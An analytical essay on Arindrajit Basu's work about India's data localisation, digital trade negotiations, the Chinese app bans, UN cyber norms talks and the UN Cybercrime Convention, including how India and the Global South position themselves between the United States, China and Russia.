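Basu uses a framework from Karthik Nachiappan's book *Does India Negotiate?* (2019) to answer critics who have long accused India of blocking international agreements out of habit or ideology. The framework explains India's conduct in international talks by its strategic interests, the capacity and unity of its government institutions, and pressure from groups inside and outside the country. In one of Nachiappan's cases, tobacco control, India helped promote a strong treaty and passed a similar law at home three days before countries adopted the treaty.

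Basu finds that India had clear interests in the economic value of data and in police access to it, and that its institutions were unusually united. The commerce ministry opposed the plurilateral talks at the WTO, the foreign ministry repeated its arguments at the G20, and several ministries and regulators wrote localisation rules at home. Outside pressure was divided, with Reliance and Paytm on one side and American companies and the US government on the other.

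His best example of flexibility is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement among Asian and Pacific countries. In October 2019 India blocked its e-commerce chapter, citing "essential security interest and national interests". About ten days later it let the chapter through on condition that the exceptions for public policy and essential security remained. India then left RCEP for a different reason, fear of a surge in imports, especially from China.

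The RCEP chapter bans compulsory localisation, but its exceptions are very wide. A government can decide for itself that a restriction is necessary for a legitimate public policy, provided the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. If it invokes essential security, the other members cannot dispute the claim. By contrast, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has no public policy exception to its ban on compulsory local servers. RCEP's exceptions meant that India gave up little. The episode shows that India would accept a rule it could largely avoid, but does not show whether it would accept one that forced it to change its policy.

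Nachiappan's framework shows that India had reasons for refusing, but it does not show that those reasons were good. Kugler, in *The Great Disconnect in India's Digital Trade Policy*, argues that India's policies seem to undermine its own technology sector. Gurjar (2026), in *WTO Digital Trade*, lists India among the largest exporters of digitally delivered services in 2025, so the sector has a great deal to lose. Indian software companies need to receive data from foreign customers, and they would suffer if other countries copied India's restrictions.

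### A doctrine for data

Basu supported India's resistance at the WTO but thought it could not remain the country's whole strategy. In 2022 he warned that India could become an "unwitting standard-taker" if countries wrote the rules elsewhere. His alternative starts with domestic reform, because Indian agencies could obtain personal information without a judge's approval or parliamentary oversight, and the 2019 bill would have let the government exempt them from its rules. He pointed to the EU, whose top court had struck down a data-transfer arrangement with the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. India could hardly demand similar protection from other countries while its own agencies had such wide powers.

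Basu wanted India to promote a general doctrine of data sovereignty internationally, modelled on permanent sovereignty over natural resources. Newly independent countries developed that principle in the 1950s because they thought international law favoured foreign investors. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1962. Under the principle as it now stands, a state may take over a foreign company's property only in the public interest and with appropriate compensation. India supported the principle without rejecting foreign investment, and later used it in negotiations on climate change and the law of the sea.

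The analogy has an obvious weakness, because data can be copied and oil cannot. Shipping a barrel of oil abroad leaves the country with one barrel fewer, but an Indian hospital can keep using a medical record after a company sends a copy abroad. The doctrine's main purpose, to stop foreigners from exhausting something a country cannot replace, therefore does not apply. Compensation also works differently, since a company that loses an oil field loses its business there, while a company that must leave a copy of its data in India still has the original. In this respect, the copying rule in the 2018 draft was much milder than a nationalisation.

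Unlike oil, data also concerns particular people, who have rights in it against their own government, including a right to privacy. Basu is aware of the danger and criticised Indian policymakers for calling data a "natural resource" without working out what the metaphor implied. His argument seems to rely more on the politics of the doctrine than on any likeness between data and oil. Developing countries agreed on a broad principle and used it to win better terms in later negotiations. That could work for data, but they would have to specify in the principle who benefits.

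Kovacs and Ranganathan of the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group, doubt that ordinary Indians would benefit from localisation. Their paper *Data sovereignty of whom* examines localisation as a central part of the Indian state's claim to sovereignty. Basu's chapter quotes their conclusion that localisation seems to cause "a transfer of power to domestic elites" and does little to return sovereignty to the people. A rule that forces Google to use Indian data centres, for example, may enrich Reliance and make it easier for police to access data without giving users any more control.

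Basu shares much of this concern. He warned India against hasty measures that would shift power from foreign "digital titans" to Indian ones at the expense of small businesses and consumers. His safeguards are constitutional limits on the state, active enforcement of competition law and genuine public consultation. *The Localisation Gambit* goes further by making privacy protection and checks on surveillance preconditions for localisation. The sequence matters because once a company has moved its data to India, the government has less reason to limit its own access. The Reserve Bank issued its localisation order before India had a data protection law.

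Basu advised negotiating exceptions to trade agreements like those in RCEP and breaking digital trade into parts. He took the second idea from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand, which he describes as letting countries choose which modules to follow. India might, for example, accept common rules on electronic signatures but leave data flows until its domestic law was ready. The trade lawyer James Bacchus makes a similar case in *The Digital Decide*, but warns that an agreement among many countries could settle on the "lowest common denominator".

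### The 2023 Act and India's recent trade policy

Drawing on the 2021 committee report, Basu predicted in his chapter that India's final data protection law would have a "stringent" localisation rule. But the government withdrew the bill in 2022, and the text of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general requirement to keep data in India. Companies need no approval to send data abroad, although the government can restrict transfers by notification, as Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) explain in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The failed prediction also counts against Nachiappan's framework as a tool for prediction, since Basu had found the government united behind localisation.

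The government kept the power to localise data later. Draft rules under the Act let it require certain large or important companies of its choosing to store specified personal data, and the traffic data about its movement, only in India. Tech Policy Press' *Data Localization* objects that this leaves the executive free to decide who must localise which data. The final rules of November 2025 kept this power. A company now has more freedom than under the 2018 draft but less certainty, because a notification could change its duties without a vote in Parliament. Basu criticised this kind of executive discretion in the 2019 bill.

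He was more accurate about trade, where he expected India to stay out of the WTO's plurilateral talks but thought it might be flexible in bilateral ones. India signed an agreement with Britain in July 2025 and concluded negotiations with the EU in January 2026. The British agreement has a digital trade chapter but appears to postpone the question of data. It does not guarantee free data flows, and only commits India to consult Britain if India grants them to another country. This is more cautious than Basu's advice to accept a rule with exceptions. The EU has its own limits on exporting personal data, so a broad promise of free flows would have been awkward for both the EU and India.

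Staying out of the WTO talks has hurt India less than Basu feared, at least on data. The participants could not agree on data flows, localisation or source code, as Elms describes in *The Missing Dimension*. Their finished agreement leaves out all three. The United States did not join it either.

The agreement now has 67 participants, but it remains outside the WTO's rules because other members have not consented. The participants announced interim arrangements to apply it among themselves, with the WTO's director-general as depositary. In July 2026 India and Pakistan challenged the use of WTO staff and institutions for an agreement that lacked consensus. The United States and Brazil also had doubts, and the United States said it was "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Some participants are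 going ahead anyway. In October Switzerland opened a public consultation on it that will run until 28 January 2027, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *WTO*.

The ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions has lapsed because ministers failed to extend it at their March 2026 conference, as Giri (2026) reports in *WTO E-Commerce Moratorium*. India can now tax these transmissions, as it had wanted, but other countries can also tax India's electronic exports.

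India's position on plurilateral agreements may be softening. On 16 September 2026 it circulated principles for safeguards under which the WTO could accept them, days after a BRICS summit in New Delhi called for "appropriate pathways" to bring them in. This is closer to Basu's advice to negotiate than India's flat opposition was. However, the proposal covers the procedure for accepting agreements and leaves the safeguards themselves for later. Experts disagree about whether India has changed its mind or mainly wants to appear more conciliatory, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026).

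## India between the United States and China, and the Global South in UN cyber talks

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on the two countries' disputed border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, and by late 2021 it had banned more than 200. India was already resisting American demands on data at the WTO, and now it was also cutting itself off from some Chinese technology.

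### The app bans

The government used Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows it to block online content on a few grounds, including defence, public order, and India's sovereignty and integrity. These grounds come from Article 19(2) of the Constitution, which sets out when the state may restrict free speech. Privacy is not one of them, so although the first announcement accused the apps of sending users' data abroad without permission, the government had to treat this as a threat to the country.

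Basu took the security concern seriously in his 2021 essay on data sovereignty. A 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work, although he cites scholars who say the law is less absolute than it appears and that companies sometimes resist. But he thought India was also using the bans to put economic pressure on China in a military dispute and to limit Chinese companies' share of its digital market. India was also restricting Chinese investment and considering limits on Huawei's role in 5G trials. He saw these measures as parts of one decoupling strategy, and wanted India to limit the harm to its consumers.

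The privacy rationale is weak, given that Basu criticizes India's own surveillance law in the same essay. A ban on TikTok may keep a teenager's data from Beijing, but it does not stop Indian agencies from collecting it without a judge's approval. The government could reply that a hostile foreign state is a different kind of danger, since Indians cannot vote it out or sue it in an Indian court. That is a reasonable argument for the bans, but it is about security rather than privacy.

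India has remained strict about the apps while its relations with both powers have shifted. In August 2025 the government denied reports that it had unblocked TikTok. The same month Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years, and direct flights resumed that autumn. Meanwhile, the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. In February 2026 India and the United States announced a deal to lower the tariffs.

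### The Quad and *The China Gambit*

In 2021 Basu recommended the Quad as a possible coalition on data. Its members, Australia, India, Japan and the United States, first worked together on relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and revived the group in 2017. It had done little on technology by the time he wrote. Australia had put AU$500,000 into a research network, and the four leaders had published principles on technology that Basu thought needed more detail. He hoped India could use the group to shape discussions among friendly democracies, then negotiate norms in larger forums.

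The Quad probably suited India because it could join without accepting the rules on free data flows that Japan and the United States wanted. Quad members cooperate on technical standards, 5G, supply chains and AI, but have no defined programme on data flows. But such a loose group depends heavily on relations between its leaders. India was due to host a Quad summit in 2025, but it did not take place that year.

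Sukumar and Basu (2025), in *The China Gambit*, ask why the United States itself turned to informal arrangements for data. After years of promoting binding WTO rules against data localisation, it withdrew its proposals in October 2023. A month later, it dropped similar proposals in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which it had launched. It nevertheless continued to promote open data flows through groups that do not make binding rules.

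They reviewed official statements and policies from 2020 to 2024, mainly from the White House, the US Trade Representative and the Commerce Department. They compared these with seven informal initiatives: the Quad, the G7, the Indo-Pacific framework, a trade and technology council with the EU, an OECD declaration on government access to data, and American programmes for Africa and for Latin America.

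They conclude that worries about China considerably influenced the change. The US government wanted to be able to stop data from reaching China. In 2024 President Biden restricted sales of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", the Commerce Department proposed rules against Chinese technology in connected cars, and Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. A binding promise of free data flows could have made such measures harder to defend.

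The United States also wanted other countries to support "trusted data flows", which would be open among partners but closed to Chinese companies and agencies. Many of those partners rely on Chinese technology and might refuse a treaty that singled out China. They could join an informal group more easily, because each would decide how much to commit to.

Some of the evidence is direct. Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, defended the WTO withdrawal by arguing that data flows into China and not back out. But Sukumar and Basu also rely heavily on timing, and they wrongly write that a G7 statement on trusted data flows came only days before the withdrawal. Their own timeline puts it five months earlier. The Quad and the programmes for Africa and Latin America do not explicitly deal with cross-border data flows.

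Other scholars think the United States mainly wanted room to regulate its own technology giants and protect workers. Sukumar and Basu accept that there were several motives, and an email they cite shows why these are hard to separate. In January 2023 the trade activist Lori Wallach warned Tai that open-data rules could conflict with limits on data flows to China. Campaigners against Big Tech were using a security argument for a cause they already supported. The article makes a good case that concern about China was a motive, but does not establish that it was the main one.

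The change brought Washington closer to India's position. US officials said they needed "policy space", which India had wanted to keep at the WTO. Sukumar and Basu expected the second Trump administration to continue the informal approach, with small deals that kept data away from Chinese companies. The administration's departure from two international cyber groups in early 2026 suggests it is less interested in coalitions than they expected.

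### From expert groups to a permanent UN forum

The UN cyber talks began with a Russian proposal in the late 1990s for a treaty to ban information weapons. The United States and its allies did not want one. As a compromise, the General Assembly set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a small group of officials from selected countries, which first met in 2004. Six such groups had met by 2021. They worked by consensus, and their recommendations were not binding.

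The 2015 group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. Sukumar and Basu (2024) point out in *Back to the territorial state* that this norm covers operations that damage a power grid or stop it from working, but may not cover a state breaking into the grid's network to spy or prepare for a later attack.

The next group failed to reach agreement in 2017, and the process split the following year. Achten (2019), in *New U.N. Debate on Cybersecurity in the Context of International Security*, describes how Russia and other countries proposed an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. The United States proposed another expert group. Each presented the other's resolution as incompatible with its own, but most states voted for both, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. India also voted for both. Indonesia, Malaysia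 and the Philippines said they would have preferred a single resolution.

The working group let many more developing countries take part. The African Group and the G77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN, made frequent statements, and many members wanted help to build their own cyber defences. But the old disputes continued. Basu, Poetranto and Lau, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2021, described how China and Russia used the talks to seek more state control over the internet.

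States agreed partly because they avoided the hardest subjects. RUSI's *UN Norms* explains that they left out espionage, privacy and data protection, and discussed offensive cyber operations only in general terms. In July 2025 they agreed to replace the working group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It is open to all members, works by consensus and has a thematic group on helping countries build capacity. States scheduled its first organisational meeting for March 2026.

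The new forum removes the need to renew the talks every few years, but RUSI expects the earlier omissions to make it hard for any successor to deal with major security problems. Russia still wants a treaty. RUSI's *Avoiding Deadlock Ahead of Future UN Cyber Security Negotiations* recounts that in one earlier round of the working group, Russia and its co-sponsors withheld their agreement on the last day because the draft report did not include a commitment to discuss their proposal.

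### What Russia and China wanted from the cybercrime convention

Russia had more success with a cybercrime treaty. The Council of Europe had already drafted one, the 2001 Budapest Convention. Russia helped negotiate it but refused to sign, mainly because one article lets police access data in another country without that country's authorisation in some cases. China objected that nobody had consulted it and that such rules should be negotiated at the UN. In December 2019, with India's support, the General Assembly passed a Russian resolution to negotiate a new treaty. Talks began in 2022, and the Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024.

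Sukumar and Basu studied what Russia and China tried to put into the treaty text. They examined six sets of proposals from the talks, including two drafts marked with states' changes, and watched recorded statements by the main participants, but could not cover the closed meetings. They argue that both countries used a treaty on crime to pursue the much broader aim of giving governments more power over a network that Western states and companies had shaped.

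Some proposals would have limited Western spying and cyber operations. Russia wanted states to criminalise software that could interfere with critical information systems or copy information from them. China proposed that a state should not bypass security measures to collect data stored in another country if this broke that country's laws. Both countries reportedly conduct such operations, but Sukumar and Basu suggest that they could escape their own rules by using private hackers and denying responsibility. However, Russia's proposal would have had governments outlaw the software itself, so it could have covered private hackers too.

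Other proposals would have given governments more power over people and companies. Suppose an exiled journalist uses an email provider in Kenya, and her home government asks Kenya for her messages. Russia wanted to remove clauses that would let Kenya refuse because the offence was political or because her home government was persecuting her for her opinions. Russia also wanted each state to have jurisdiction over acts abroad that had criminal effects on its territory.

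China was more selective. It wanted a "true and sufficient" link before a state could claim jurisdiction, and did not support Russia's attempt to remove the treaty's human rights safeguards altogether. It also did not join Russia in trying to restore the provision on critical information systems after the chair dropped it. Sukumar and Basu attribute this partly to China's greater economic stake in a stable internet. They also mention American claims that the Chinese military has broken into US infrastructure, which would give China a reason not to press for criminal penalties.

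Russia lost on many of these points. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, it sought a treaty against "extremism" and "subversion" but got one that covers hacking and fraud. States can still refuse a request for evidence if they have good reason to think its purpose is to persecute someone for their political opinions. Russia also objected to the convention's title because it was narrower than the original mandate, according to ORF Middle East.

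But civil society groups had good reason to dislike the convention, which lets governments seek electronic evidence for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes online criticism with such a sentence can therefore use the treaty to ask for evidence against a critic, even though the treaty does not make criticism a crime. The country receiving the request would have to recognise the danger and refuse.

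### India's "passive" diplomacy

India has belonged to five of the six expert groups, so it has had many chances to influence cyber norms. Basu (2019), in *India’s Role in Global Cyber Policy Formulation*, complained that it had used them poorly, making two "broad and unoriginal" statements in the General Assembly and largely repeating other countries' points in the working group. He wanted India to explain how it thought international law applied in cyberspace, for example when a cyberattack would justify self-defence. This would warn adversaries what to expect and help India lead other developing countries.

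Part of the difficulty came from disagreement and staff changes within the Indian government. In talks on internet governance, the foreign ministry favoured rule-making by states, while the IT and telecoms departments switched between that and a larger role for companies and civil society. India also lost influence in one UN group after the foreign ministry moved an experienced negotiator, B.N. Reddy, to another post.

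Basu developed his explanation in a 2023 chapter, *India's "passive" multistakeholder cyber diplomacy*, in *Building an International Cybersecurity Regime*, edited by Ian Johnstone, Arun Sukumar and Joel Trachtman. *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement* (Basu, 2024) draws on this work. Basu calls India's diplomacy "passive", but he means that India still takes part. India acknowledges each side's view on the most divisive questions without choosing between them, and works actively on practical matters. For instance, it accepts that international law applies in cyberspace but has not explained how in any detail. It says little at the UN about data sovereignty, which it defends loudly at home.

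India's most consistent practical proposal is a Global Cybersecurity Cooperation Portal, a website where states could share documents and find training events. It would especially help countries with small foreign ministries, and neither camp has much reason to oppose it.

Basu explains India's passivity with the same three factors he used for trade. India has a strong interest in cybersecurity because attackers have hit its power grids, health systems and nuclear plants. But non-binding UN norms are unlikely to stop such attacks, so India prefers joint exercises and agreements with particular partners. The ministries have put little effort into a common position because the talks are a low priority. Indian companies and civil society groups have mostly concentrated on domestic laws that affect them sooner.

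This approach leaves India free to decide each case separately. Chinese suppliers were strong in its telecoms market because their equipment was often cheaper, and India turned decisively against them in 5G only after the Galwan clash. Basu sees this as a practical judgement about cost and security. But India's passivity also lets other countries write the norms, which conflicts with its ambition to lead.

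Basu's view seems to have softened. In 2019 he wanted India to take a clear public position, while in 2024 he advised other countries to stop looking for India's doctrine and find practical projects it cared about. In a 2020 post, *Will India negotiate in cyberspace?*, Basu and Nachiappan identified three trends that might make India more assertive: its disputes with China, new government cyber bodies, and more interest from academics and civil society. By Basu's account, India was still passive more than three years later.

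EU Cyber Direct describes much the same behaviour as "strategic ambiguity" and says India presents itself as a bridge between the camps. But it thinks India's commitment to state sovereignty puts it somewhat closer to China and Russia. At the last round of the cybercrime talks, in August 2024, India voted with Russia and Iran to delete a clause that protected human rights, but they lost by 102 votes to 23.

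The cybercrime convention is also a good test of Basu's explanation. If India is passive because cyber norms are not binding, it should be more active on a binding treaty. The evidence is mixed. India spent five years negotiating the text, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026). Yet Sukumar and Basu do not list India among the supporters or opponents of the main Russian and Chinese proposals in September 2023.

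### The convention since its adoption

The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. By 14 September 2026, 82 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it. India had not signed, though it had just hosted a BRICS summit that backed the treaty. India signed on 25 September, as IANS's *EAM Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention* (2026) reports. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the convention would strengthen cooperation for a safer digital future, according to Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026).

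The EU also signed in Hanoi, so India's signature does not necessarily mean it has moved towards Russia. India has always opposed the Budapest Convention, and the new treaty gives it another way to ask for evidence stored abroad, though India must still ratify it. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, and unless it joins, the treaty will do little to speed up India's requests to American companies.

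States are still arguing over how the UN Cybercrime Convention will work. In January 2026 they failed to agree on civil society's role in meetings of the convention's members (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, which could make it hard for human rights groups to report that a government was misusing the treaty.

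In January 2027 states will meet to consider negotiating an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. Russia plans to submit the convention to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, because it does not accept every provision.

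### Is the Global South a group?

India is not the only country that avoids taking sides. In their 2025 article for E-IR, an online publisher on international relations, Barrinha and Basu identify three kinds of behaviour that they think are common across the Global South:

- **Neutrality on ideological disputes.** In the working group and the cybercrime talks, most developing countries neither endorsed nor opposed the proposals that divided the great powers. Iran and North Korea were exceptions and sided firmly with Russia and China, while some smaller developing countries leaned towards the United States.
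- **Selective engagement.** Developing countries speak up when their security or development is at stake. In talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on technology, the G77 and China called for fair cross-border data flows that would do the most for development.
- **Partnerships across camps.** Some governments rejected American warnings that Huawei and ZTE equipment could help China spy on them. They knew that the United States and its intelligence partners had conducted similar surveillance.

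The behaviour in the last item is not limited to developing countries. *The China Gambit* describes European and Asian economies that work with the United States while depending on Chinese technology. The Global South may differ in its reason for doing so, which Barrinha and Basu trace to anger at an unequal international order.

The claim of neutrality also needs qualifying, because some developing countries had clear and conflicting views on how much power police should have. Sukumar and Basu found that many developing countries stayed silent on the Russian and Chinese proposals, but they also list a good number that did not. Egypt, Morocco and Tanzania supported weaker safeguards on requests for evidence, while Algeria, Brazil, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines opposed them. Uganda, Senegal and Namibia were among the countries that resisted weaker human rights protections.

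Barrinha and Basu argue that the group's influence depends on three conditions. Its members must be consistent about development and rights, including in how they govern the internet at home. They must keep working with many partners without giving in to the United States or China. And emerging powers such as India, Brazil and Indonesia must promote the interests of poorer countries as well as their own.

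India has a mixed record on all three. It shuts down the internet at home more readily than its democratic language abroad suggests. It still works with rival powers, but the American tariffs showed how much that can cost. Its cooperation portal would help smaller states, and three days before signing the cybercrime convention, Jaishankar chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York. Neither the portal nor the meeting shows that India would accept a worse deal for itself so that these countries could benefit.

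Critics often object that the term "Global South" hides such differences, and Barrinha and Basu's defence of it as a "mood" only partly answers this objection. Countries that share a mood can unite behind a broad demand, such as help with cyber defence, but their shared mood is a poor predictor of how Ghana and Egypt will vote on police access to data. Barrinha and Basu leave open whether more precise terms will eventually replace "Global South".
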